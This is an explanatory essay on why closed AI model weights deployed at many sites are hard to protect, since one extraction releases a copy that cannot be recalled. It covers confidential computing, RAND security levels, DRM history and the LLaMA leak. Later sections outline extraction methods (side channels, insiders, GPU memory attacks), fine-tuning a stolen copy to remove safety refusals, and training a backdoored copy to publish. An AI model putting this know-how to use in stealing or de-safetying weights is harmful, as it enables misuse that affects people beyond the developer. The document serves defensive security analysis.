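# The break-once-run-anywhere asymmetry in protecting deployed model weights

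## Where model weights are deployed and what protects them

"Break once, run anywhere" means that defeating the protection in one place yields an unprotected copy that works everywhere. This is an old problem in copy protection for films and games, and it also applies to large artificial intelligence (AI) models. A developer may run its model in many data centres, some of which belong to other organisations, and it has to protect the model in all of them because a thief needs to succeed in only one. How serious this is depends a good deal on practical facts, starting with where the copies are and what protects them.

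Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model handles language, code or images well. A thief wants the file that stores these weights. Most leading companies keep it private, and customers send requests to the model over an application programming interface (API). Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares this to renting a car whose engine the driver may not examine. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, publish the file instead. Guarding particular copies is then pointless, so the asymmetry is a problem for closed models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, leaves out open models for the same reason.

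To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it predicts the next word fragment, or token. It then repeats the process for each following token. None of this requires the developer. RAND counted only two things that a holder of the weights still lacks, computing power and the model's architecture. The estimated cost of computing power is less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief might infer the architecture, the plan for which numbers to multiply together, from the structure of the file. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, which would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output at half a cent per thousand. These are rough outside estimates from 2024, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that better estimates would hardly close it.

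*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), contrasts weights with stolen research ideas. A training method is valuable only to a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it, or who can sell it to someone who does, whereas a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability".

The file is large, though not unwieldy. Its size is the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so take an invented model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, or two bytes:

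1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A common form of compression stores each parameter in one byte, which reduces the file to 1 terabyte. Using half a byte reduces it to 500 gigabytes. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's parameters fill terabytes, so the example is the right order of magnitude. RAND thought the size helped the defender, because terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice than a document, but that much data also fits on a portable drive.

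### Who controls the machine

A site is a separately operated place that stores or runs a complete, usable copy of the weights. Extraction means obtaining such a copy outside the protection meant to contain it. For security, sites differ mainly in who can physically access the machine, who can watch its traffic, and who can log in with full privileges.

| Place | Building | Network | Administrators |
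|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff |
| Partner cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's staff for the hardware, developer's staff for the software that serves the model |
| Hardware of a customer or government | Customer, or a hosting company | Customer, or a hosting company | Depends on the contract |
| Consumer device | Owner | Owner | Owner |

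Once a developer has kept outsiders out of its own data centre, the main remaining risk is its own people. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many of them should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

Developers cannot meet demand from their own buildings, so they rent accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units or GPUs, that run AI models) from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in memory, describes how this arrangement divides control. The developer runs a virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside a physical one, and trusts what it has installed there. The cloud company owns the servers and the cables between them, and other tenants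 may share the same racks. The paper also distinguishes training from deployment. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model goes into service, the developer copies a fixed set of weights to many machines and leaves it there for long periods.

The clearest public case of closed weights on a government's own machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij’s Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)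 announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network by late August. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share Venado, so three institutions use the model but the weights are at one site. Los Alamos planned another AI machine for 2026, for basic science, and did not say whether OpenAI's weights would go there too.

Google sells something similar as a standard product, which makes Venado look like a special arrangement for one government customer. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini, Google's family of closed models, running on dedicated hardware that Google manages and the customer connects to its own local network. Google Cloud also offers an air-gapped version, with no link to outside networks, and advertises installations from a single server to hundreds of racks. When Google announced the plan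 in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first closed frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support this for their latest models.

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company, began to offer Gemini to businesses and public bodies from its own data centres, connected or fully air-gapped, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). This moved the weights a step further from their developer. "Google doesn't own this hardware," Cirrascale's Driggers says in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*; either Cirrascale or the customer does. He adds that this is the actual model, not a cut-down version, and that rivals' on-premises offers are "a lot different". Because he is selling the product, his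 view of the competition deserves some caution, but he is a good source on who owns his company's servers.

Phones and laptops expose weights the most, because the owner controls the whole device. A two-terabyte weight file is too large to use on one. A hypothetical small model with three billion parameters at half a byte each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which does fit. A developer can put such a model on millions of devices, but a thief who extracts it does not get the frontier model.

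Nobody outside the companies can count the sites, so any total is a guess. Venado is the only customer-owned site in these examples for which public documents identify the specific machine. Google and Cirrascale do not say in their service announcements how many installations exist or who has them. Developers name the cloud companies they work with, but they do not usually disclose which buildings hold full copies of the weights, how many copies there are or who has administrator rights over them.

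### From encrypted file to running model

Guards and locked doors work for a developer's own building. On somebody else's machine the developer needs protection that holds even against the person who owns the machine, and the usual tool is a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to keep data secret from everything outside it, including the machine's owner and its operating system. The industry's name for computing in such areas is confidential computing. It relies on attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about what it is and what software it runs, which the developer checks before releasing any keys. In outline, the procedure goes like this:

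1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site, over a network or on a drive. Whoever carries or stores the file can do nothing with it, because the key stays behind.
2. At the site, the processor loads the serving software into the trusted execution environment and computes a digest of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the code.
3. The processor signs the digest with a secret key that belongs to that particular chip. The signature also covers a random number that the developer has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old statement. This is the attestation.
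4. The developer's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the digest matches approved software. If both are in order, it sends the decryption key, wrapped so that only this trusted execution environment can open it.
5. The software decrypts the weights, loads them into the accelerator's memory and starts to answer requests.

Google Cloud describes protection of this kind for Gemini on connected hardware, using confidential virtual machines and remote attestation through Intel's SGX technology. On recent NVIDIA chips, the protected zone also includes the GPU. Jain and colleagues explain that the hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same protected zone, and blocks access by the cloud company's own control software. All the participating chips have to support the scheme, because one unprotected machine breaks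 the protection. NVIDIA promotes the same technology as a way to keep customers' prompts and training data secret while also shielding the model's owner from unauthorised access.

Step 4 assumes a connection to the developer. An air-gapped site has none, so someone has to bring the key, or a server that can release it, to the site beforehand. After that, the developer may no longer be able to withhold the key the next time the model is started.

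The weights become plaintext at step 5. Encryption can protect the file in storage and on its way to the chip, but ordinary multiplication needs the unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but all are far too slow for a model of this size. On current GPUs, Jain and colleagues write, the weights stay in plaintext in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the GPU, for as long as the service runs. The hardware restricts who may read that memory but does not encrypt its contents, because the GPU reads the weights for every token and encryption at that speed would add too much overhead. Someone who physically probes the chip might still recover the weights. Cutting the power clears the memory, which seems to be the basis for the claim that the model on Cirrascale's servers vanishes when someone pulls the plug.

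With a trusted execution environment, the weights still exist in plaintext, but only inside a few chips rather than throughout a building. That helps a lot if the chips are secure. Many operators do without it. Jain and colleagues put the delay it adds at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and they say that most models in service today run without this protection. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production, although its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step. Los Alamos did not say in its announcement whether Venado uses it. Google and Cirrascale now sell a service that depends on it, so a copy of Gemini on a stranger's server may have stronger hardware protection than a copy of some other model in an ordinary partner cloud.

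### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether these protections are enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The table gives rough upper limits on the resources for a single operation, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The last column lists a few of the measures RAND adds at each level.

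| Levels | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system |
| OC3 / SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent security layers |
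| OC4 / SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate, four layers |
| OC5 / SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, state infrastructure | Completely isolated network, eight layers |

Confidential computing first appears at SL4, which also includes everything from the lower levels, so a site with the right chips but careless staff does not reach SL4. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers or most of them, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet attainable and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it.

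As early as SL2, RAND calls for the developer to gather all copies of the weights into a limited number of monitored systems, which is hard to reconcile with wide deployment. RAND describes this step as a prerequisite for many other controls and warns that a less secure extra copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. A developer that ships weights to customers adds copies, and has to make each new site as secure as the existing ones.

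The levels summarize the judgement of a few dozen interviewed experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

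## Why one extraction is enough and whether a stolen copy can be recalled

Film studios, record companies and game publishers had this problem long before anyone had weights to guard. A studio presses the same film onto millions of discs, and a single customer who gets past the copy protection can put the film online for everybody else. Four people at Microsoft described the mechanism in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to tapes and discs that friends hand to one another. They made three assumptions:

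1. A fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

On these assumptions, popular material will leak from every protection system, either because some users are skilled enough to defeat it or because somebody gets hold of the material before the publisher has protected it. Once an unprotected copy is in circulation, the strength of the protection on the other discs hardly matters, because nobody needs to attack them.

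The phrase "break-once, break everywhere" described one way of failing. By September 2002, people on a cryptography mailing list were also writing "break once run everywhere". *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy* (2005), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, used that second phrase for content that ends up on a website after a single failure. The failure could be an attack on the encryption, an attack on one customer's device, or a leak by an employee of the product's maker. "Break once, run anywhere" expresses the same idea with one word changed.

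### Ten sites and a thousand

Biddle and colleagues limited their claim to what is "widely distributed", by which they meant mass-market distribution to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people usually hold. The claim clearly covers weights that a developer puts on customers' phones, as it does films, but it is harder to say whether it covers weights in data centres.

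With ten sites, a developer knows every operator by name, has a contract with each and can send inspectors. Companies handle industrial secrets in much the same way. With a thousand sites the operators still have names and contracts, but the developer will know very few of the people who work for them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that twenty people at each site have administrator rights:

10 sites × 20 people = 200 people

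1,000 sites × 20 people = 20,000 people

A developer could itself vet the 200 people at ten sites, but it would have to trust other organisations to vet most of the 20,000 at a thousand sites. Weights held at ten sites therefore look like an industrial secret that an uncomfortable number of people can access, while weights held at a thousand are probably closer to a mass-market product.

Even then, the first of the three assumptions does not automatically carry over to model weights. A skilled pirate can get a film by buying the disc, but a skilled weight thief still has to break into a site or recruit somebody there, and we cannot work out how often that will happen from a theory of film piracy. The theory's account of what happens after the first copy gets out does carry over. Military secrets are harder to leak than films, but they are no easier to take back once leaked.

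### The argument in four premises

For weights, the argument goes like this:

1. Every site holds the same weights.
2. A copy works without the protection that surrounded it.
3. Copying is cheap.
4. No revocation reaches the copy, where revocation means an act by the developer that stops a deployed copy from running.

The thief can choose any site and get the same weights (premise 1), use them (premise 2), and turn one copy into many (premise 3). The developer cannot undo any of this (premise 4). The developer therefore keeps sole control of the weights only if the protection holds at every site for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

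Suppose the weights are deployed at n sites, and let Bᵢ mean that a complete copy has escaped from site i.

The thief has the weights if: B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ

The developer has kept them if: not B₁ and not B₂ and … and not Bₙ

The thief needs to succeed at only one of the n sites, so the developer must protect all of them. By premise 4, a successful theft is permanent, so a site that was secure for five years and failed for one afternoon counts as a failure.

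If the thief can compare sites before choosing, the theft costs only as much as robbing the cheapest one. If nine sites would cost $10 million each to rob and a tenth would cost $200,000, the average is about $9 million, but the thief pays $200,000. Spending more to protect the nine strong sites doesn't raise the thief's cost until the developer has fixed or closed the weak one.

Some of the premises are less certain than others. Premise 1 describes how developers deploy models now, and a developer could make it false by sending different models to different sites, or by sending each site only part of a model.

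Premise 2 depends on whether the protection contributes anything to the calculation. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a 2020 security textbook, describes how software companies used to sell expensive programs with a dongle, a small device that the customer had to attach to the computer. (DRM, digital rights management, is copy protection that also enforces licence terms.) The simplest dongles only supplied a serial number, and hobbyists defeated them by deleting the check from the program. Some of the best dongles performed a critical part of the computation, so a copied program was incomplete without the dongle. A trusted execution environment is more like the simple dongle, because it controls who gets the key but the weights give the same answers without it.

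Premise 3 is true of every copy after the first. Getting the first copy out of a guarded building may be very expensive. After that, the invented two-terabyte model from the previous section would take less than five hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Premise 4 is the most disputable of the four. It helps to specify what gets out in a break before testing the premise, because people who have argued about this have sometimes meant different things.

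### The method of a break and the content it releases

A break can release the content, such as a film or a weight file, and it can also release a method that other people can use on other machines. The break of the Content Scrambling System, which protected DVDs, released both. The system used 40-bit keys, which should have given about a trillion possibilities, but according to *Copyright and DRM*, the design was so poor that the effective length was 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. A Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, reverse-engineered the system and wrote a program called DeCSS, which let anyone who had it decrypt a DVD without knowing how the method worked.

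Biddle and colleagues called a system "BOBE-weak" if a break on one machine works on the others of its class, and "BOBE-strong" if what the attacker learns on one machine is useless elsewhere. A flaw or method that defeats every installation of the same design is now usually called a class break. A recent example involves Denuvo, a protection product that many PC games share. Tom's Hardware describes a bypass that uses a layer of software beneath the operating system and has again let pirates release unprotected copies of major games on launch day.

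A BOBE-strong design does not solve the problem, for reasons that came up in a September 2002 exchange on the mailing list, titled *Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM*. Palladium was Microsoft's plan for a hardware-protected vault inside ordinary PCs, and someone had asked how it could resist "break once run everywhere" if an attacker could still take the content out of one vault. Biddle (2002) answered that it was resistant for a unique secret, protected by a unique key, on a particular machine, so hacking your own computer would teach you nothing about the secrets on his. He conceded that the protection weakens for "global secrets", which many machines share, and that a hardware attack could still extract everything in the attacked machine's vault.

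Wagner (2002) replied that the answer depends on what people put in the vault. If a record company stores a new song in every customer's vault, one extraction is enough to spread it around the world, and the secrecy of the keys on all the other machines does little to help the company.

Both of them were right about their own case. Biddle was thinking of different contents in different vaults, and Wagner of the same content in all of them. Combining that difference with the transferability of the method gives four cases:

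| | Different content on each machine | Same content on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Method transfers** | An attacker can rob every machine, but has to visit each one | The content is lost after one break, and the method threatens whatever comes next |
| **Method does not transfer** | One owner loses one secret | The content is lost after one break |

The right-hand column describes weights at many sites. The developer can give each site its own key, hardware and even protection design, so that no break works twice. But the first break still releases the model, so the attacker has no reason to break into the other sites.

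Separate keys are still useful. Biddle pointed out that if many machines hold the same data encrypted under the same key, an attacker can pass on the key alone, because the recipients already have the data. If every site used the same key, typically 32 bytes long, an administrator at one site could memorise it or write it down. It would then open the encrypted file at every other site, as well as any copy made in transit. With separate keys, a thief has to either steal the particular file that his key opens or carry out the weights themselves, which means moving terabytes and, as RAND noted, gives the defender more to notice.

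Even after one model is stolen, other models are safer if the attack does not transfer to other systems. Several developers may rely on the same chips for confidential computing, so a class break in those chips would endanger all their models, as well as the first developer's next one. An attack that depended on one badly configured server would not endanger those other models.

### What renewal can and cannot save

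Renewability is the ability to restore a protection system after a break by changing its keys, code or hardware. In the early 2000s it was the best answer to the claim that copy protection was hopeless. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues agreed in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2003) that attackers would eventually break any widely used system, but they objected to designs that could not recover. The DVD industry had built its security into the players, so it could not repair the system without making every player already sold obsolete.

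They proposed to put the security code on the disc instead. A small program on each disc would run inside the player before and during playback, inspect the player and determine whether to decrypt the film. If pirates broke a particular model of player, the studio could write a countermeasure into its next disc, and owners of other players would notice nothing. They worked for Cryptography Research, a company that sold security consulting and had patents on these techniques, so they had something to gain from optimism. But they compared their scheme with credit cards, where the magnetic stripe was fundamentally insecure, yet card companies kept fraud below 0.1 per cent by detecting it and responding.

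Pay television is evidence that this can work. Subscribers' smartcards supplied the keys for decoding the broadcast, and pirates sold forged cards. *Copyright and DRM* reports that by mid-1995 the main British satellite broadcaster was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to them. Operators responded by replacing cards and by sending new code over the air to existing ones. One system, Eurocrypt, could lock out a single compromised card among ten million with fewer than fifty messages. It arranged the cards' keys in a binary tree, so each message could reach every card on a branch. A tree for ten million cards has about 24 levels, and the scheme needs roughly two messages per level.

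A developer could treat its sites the same way. If one operator proved untrustworthy, the developer could withhold the key to the next version from that site and send it to the rest.

Pay television had an advantage that weights lack, because subscribers paid for future broadcasts, which the pirate did not yet have. When the operator changed the keys, the forged card stopped working for later broadcasts, but the pirate kept any film he had already recorded. Kocher and colleagues made the same point about discs. They said that new titles would benefit from new defences, that old ones would remain more exposed, and that no technology could stop people from copying content once someone had removed its protection.

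A stolen model is like the recorded film. Take an invented timeline:

- In March a thief extracts version A from one site.
- In April the developer finds the flaw, repairs it everywhere and changes all the keys.
- In September the developer sends version B to the same sites under the new protection.

If the thief wants version B, he has to start again, because the repair closed the route he used before. Renewal therefore limits the loss to one version instead of the whole series. It doesn't affect the stolen copy of version A, which runs in October exactly as it did in March. How much that harms the developer depends partly on how much less valuable version B has made version A.

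The comparison with credit cards also fails on scale. A card company processes a huge number of payments and can write off one in a thousand. A leading AI developer has only a handful of current models, so a single theft could take a third of them. Kocher and colleagues had in mind a steady state in which a company tolerates some theft because preventing it would cost more. That makes sense for a catalogue of films, but it is much harder to defend for a model whose misuse could injure people who were never the developer's customers.

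Renewing protection after a break also depends on learning that the break happened. Studios find out because pirates publish the results, and Kocher and colleagues wanted hidden marks in those copies to reveal which player had leaked them. A spy who keeps stolen weights private gives the developer no such evidence. The developer can still change its keys on a schedule, but it cannot repair a flaw it does not know about, and the same thief may use that flaw again to steal the next version.

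### Takedown requests and prosecution

Developers can revoke a copy that is still inside the protection. *Copyright and DRM* describes a stock-control program from 1981 that displayed a fault number every few months and asked the user to phone technical support. The number contained the licence's serial number in encrypted form. If the caller claimed to be from the customer with that licence, the company gave them a password that re-enabled the program for another few months. Otherwise, it sent a salesperson. The software that serves a model at a remote site could likewise stop unless it received a fresh key every week. But these checks are in the software, not the weights, so a thief who has the weights in plaintext can load them with different serving software that doesn't require a key.

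So recalling a stolen copy would mean finding and deleting it and every copy made from it. The one large test on a well-known model came when LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, leaked in early March 2023, a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models, and Meta asked for their removal.

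The requests had an effect on those sites. Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March, alleging that a repository and most or all of the copies derived from it infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had passed on another request from Meta and warned users not to upload the weights, and that the repository named in that request was offline.

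But the weights were also on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from each other, so no central machine has to hold it. CyberScoop found the weights easy to obtain through several torrents, and someone had asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a torrent link. In June, two US senators complained in a letter that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

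A 2002 paper by Biddle and colleagues described this pattern. Lawyers easily closed the early music servers, because each had an owner they could send a legal letter to. They then brought down Napster, whose users stored the songs themselves but depended on the company's central index. Networks without a centre were harder to attack, and the paper predicted that even if those failed, people would go back to sharing among friends, which takes only a few friends when the file is popular.

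The notices also relied on copyright, and people disputed whether copyright covers numbers produced by an automatic training process. That dispute is a problem for takedown requests in general. A trade-secret claim might work instead against the original thief, but it is weaker against strangers once the secret has spread across the internet.

Prosecution can stop people, but it doesn't remove the files they have copied. In pay television it was very effective against businesses. Chris Cary sold forged satellite cards through a company in Ireland, where this was not yet illegal. The broadcaster put a spy in his Dublin office and showed that he was running the operation from Britain. It then brought a private prosecution and won. When Cary absconded from an open prison, the broadcaster's detectives tracked him to New Zealand. Removing him also hurt his customers, because they needed a supplier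 to replace their cards whenever the operator changed something, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs no supplier.

The DVD industry was less successful. It obtained injunctions against people who had put DeCSS online, but the program reappeared on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. The Norwegian government prosecuted Johansen, who won his case in 2003. By then, a conviction would not have made DeCSS less available.

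The threat of prison may deter an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive, and the police may recover the drive if they act quickly and he has not yet passed anything on. The law can do more to limit the use of stolen weights. Biddle and colleagues expected companies to be poor customers for pirated goods, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. A bank or a hospital is unlikely to build its systems on a model it knows is stolen, at least in a country where the developer can sue, but this would not stop a criminal group.

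### The machines needed to run a stolen model

Biddle and colleagues listed five requirements for a darknet: people must be able to add new objects, transmit them, search for them and store them, and they must have devices that can play them. The last requirement was easy to meet in 2002, when nearly everyone had a device that could play a song, but for very large models it is the hardest of the five.

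LLaMA came in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, the smallest version takes up 3.5 gigabytes and the largest 32.5, so a laptop could hold the first and a powerful desktop computer the second. The invented frontier model with a trillion parameters is very different. Suppose that one accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, and ignore the extra space needed for the text that the model is processing:

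| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,000 gigabytes | 25 |
| 1 byte | 1,000 gigabytes | 13 |
| Half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 7 |

These chips are expensive, and they have to be connected to each other. Somebody without them could keep the weights on a fast drive and read them in piece by piece, but the result would be almost useless. If the drive delivers 5 gigabytes per second and the model uses all its weights for every token, the most compressed version needs

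500 gigabytes ÷ 5 gigabytes per second = 100 seconds per token

A 1,000-token answer would take about 28 hours. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they would be faster, but still far too slow for most purposes.

Most individuals who might download a leaked frontier model therefore lack the hardware to run it. Those who can run it are easier to detect than someone running a small model on a laptop, because a machine with 25 accelerators usually sits in a data centre that belongs to a company with a legal department. Biddle and colleagues noticed something similar in file-sharing, where a few powerful computers supplied most of the files and made good targets for legal action.

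How long this lasts is uncertain. Compression has already reduced the requirement in the example from 25 chips to 7, with some loss of quality, and hardware is getting better and cheaper. A thief with access to enough machines for a few weeks can also use the large model to write training examples for a much smaller one, then distribute the smaller model, which would have some of the original's abilities.

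A government could go further and try to deny a thief the hardware needed to run the stolen model. It could restrict the sale of accelerators to certain countries, or require cloud companies to find out who is renting them and for what. This might work well against a criminal group, which would have to rent under a false name or buy from smugglers. Against a large state, it would mainly limit how many copies could run at once. For example, a state with 10,000 suitable accelerators could run 400 copies if each needed 25. If export controls halved its supply, it could run 200.

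Whether the difference matters depends on what the state wants. Two hundred copies may be enough to break into the computers of a few ministries, but would not be enough to offer the model to a whole country's businesses or to do research on the scale of a leading AI company. Running costs are unlikely to discourage a state that can spend $10 million on a single theft, since another $10 million would buy more than 2 trillion tokens at RAND's estimated price.

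The Dr. Dobb's article proposed a more ambitious form of denial, in which every computer would contain a supervising program that its owner could not alter. Each week the program would download descriptions of protected works, and it would stop or slow down any it detected that the owner had not paid for. A pirate would still have the file but would get little use from it. An equivalent for AI would be a chip that detects particular stolen weights and blocks them from running.

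This would be the nearest thing to a recall, but it would have large gaps. It would not affect chips already sold, or chips from a country that declined to take part. The thief could also retrain the model slightly, changing most of the weights but little of the behaviour, so the chip would need a way to recognise altered copies. The article claimed that its methods could recognise disguised programs and music. It is unclear whether similar methods would work for weights against a well-funded laboratory with time to experiment.

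### Public release and secret theft

The measures above depend on someone knowing about the theft. The four premises hold for both a leak on a public forum and a secret theft by an intelligence service, but in the second case the developer may not know to use these measures.

| | Public release | Secret theft by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds out | Almost immediately | Late, or never |
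| Takedown requests | Clear the large, lawful hosts | Have no recipient |
| Prosecution | Deters companies and careless sharers | May catch an insider, but hardly touches the state |
| Need for hardware | Excludes most individuals | A minor obstacle for a state with its own data centres |
| Likely users | Anyone with suitable machines | The state and those it trusts |

A public release reaches more people than a secret theft, including some nobody would choose to give the model to, but everyone knows it has happened. The developer still has the same model and can test what it can do, for instance by looking for flaws in widely used software so that the owners can fix them before attackers exploit them. After a secret theft, the targets have no warning.

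A state that steals a model has good reasons not to share it, since publishing the file would end the state's advantage over those who lack the model. A secret theft may therefore add only one user for years, while a public leak adds thousands within a day. Which is worse depends on the state and the model. The public leak is probably worse if the main danger is that small groups could use the model to build weapons, and the secret theft is probably worse if the main danger is that a rival government gains a military or economic lead.

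The secret copy may also leak. The thief stores the weights on his own machines, which the developer cannot inspect and other thieves may attack. Those machines are one more place the model can leak from, and no contract or security standard covers them.

### What the thief can change

RAND describes weight theft as giving an attacker direct access to a developer's "crown jewels" and the ability to exploit them for his own purposes. That includes control over the model's behaviour. When people use a model through the developer's API, several safeguards are separate from the model itself. Programs on the developer's servers filter requests and answers and log what each customer does, and staff can close an account. A thief who has the weights can run the model without these safeguards and doesn't have to defeat any of them.

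Safety training is different because it is inside the weights. After teaching a model to predict text, a developer trains it further on examples of how it should behave, including refusals of dangerous requests. This changes the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so a stolen copy will also tend to refuse. But the thief can train the copy further on examples in which the model complies, until it produces similar answers, and save the new weights. This is fine-tuning, the ordinary way to adapt a model to a new task. It takes more memory than running the model, but only a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training.

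Publishers of open models have already accepted this loss of control. *OML* (2024), a proposal for letting people download models while their creators keep some control, notes that creators who release weights in the usual way can no longer enforce safety constraints or prevent unethical uses. Anyone who downloads an open model can modify it and combine it with other systems, and a thief can do the same with a closed one. But the publisher of an open model could consider this before releasing it. The developer of a closed model may have judged it safe to deploy because of filters and monitoring that the stolen copy lacks.

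The thief can also train the model on his own documents or give it tools that the developer would have refused to connect. He can train a copy to behave badly in circumstances that only he knows and then publish it, and people who download it will have trouble telling it from the original.

Making the model generally more capable is much harder for the thief. That takes data, experienced researchers and a lot of computing power, and a thief who had all of these would have had less reason to steal. If the developer discovers that the model writes insecure code or is vulnerable to a certain kind of manipulation, it can fix its own copies, but the thief doesn't receive those corrections and has to find and fix the fault himself.

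## What it takes to extract weights at one site

A thief can do all this only with a complete copy of the weights, and to get one he has to do three things. He has to reach the weights in plaintext, or the encrypted file and its key. He then has to move the data to a machine he controls. And he has to go unnoticed until he has all of it, because a defender who sees the theft in progress can cut the connection or the power.

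A thief at the developer's own data centre is an outsider or a disloyal employee, and has to get past locks, guards and network monitoring that the developer controls. When the model runs on a customer's hardware, the customer controls those defences and may be the thief. Most customers are presumably honest, but the developer still relies on their staff to keep outsiders away, and few customers have a security team that could resist a foreign intelligence service.

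### The methods available to an attacker

RAND lists nine groups of attack vectors, 38 in total (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights). Attackers have used the vast majority against real computer systems. The table merges the nine groups into six and adds what changes for someone who owns or administers the machine.

| Kind of method | Number | Examples | For an owner or administrator |
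|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking (unauthorised code, stolen credentials, flaws in access control, ways around it) | 15 | Unpatched software, guessed passwords, a less secure extra copy | Mostly unnecessary, except against a trusted execution environment |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampered machine-learning software, imitating the model from its answers | Easier to tamper with the software; imitation is no easier |
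| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reaching an air-gapped network, side channels | Much easier, because the cables and the room are his |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Portable devices, armed break-in, defeating hardware protection | He is already in the room, so only the hardware protection is left |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, vendors with access | Easier if he orders the equipment and hires the maintenance firm |
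| People | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planting a job candidate | An owner can simply instruct his own staff |

A side channel is a by-product of computing, such as timing or radio emissions, from which an attacker can infer a secret.

The owner of the building can log in with full privileges and open the servers. An administrator who doesn't own the building can also log in with full privileges, but he may not be able to open a server without a colleague noticing. A maintenance technician may be able to open the server but not log in.

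RAND's experts also scored how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, and they counted a method as successful if it helped the attacker, even if he needed several others to get the weights. The scores are therefore not the chances of losing the weights. The experts judged eight of the methods probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5.

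The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, recruited staff and side channels. These are largely the methods that possession of the hardware makes easier. Expert judgement is therefore least reliable on the risks that a developer considering customer-owned sites most needs to understand.

### Reaching the weights or their key

Without confidential computing, somebody with full control of the serving machine can read the weights from its memory. Jain and colleagues describe three other positions from which an attacker could get the raw bytes without touching the developer's software: another computer on the same network, another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed links, and physical access to the server. They cite Hermes, an attack that reconstructed neural networks exactly by listening to traffic between the main processor and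 the GPU, and TunnelS, which copied a GPU's memory during idle moments on that connection. Serving software stores the weights in long, regular blocks, so an attacker with only the raw bytes can still work out where each layer begins. CloakLM scrambles the layout for this reason.

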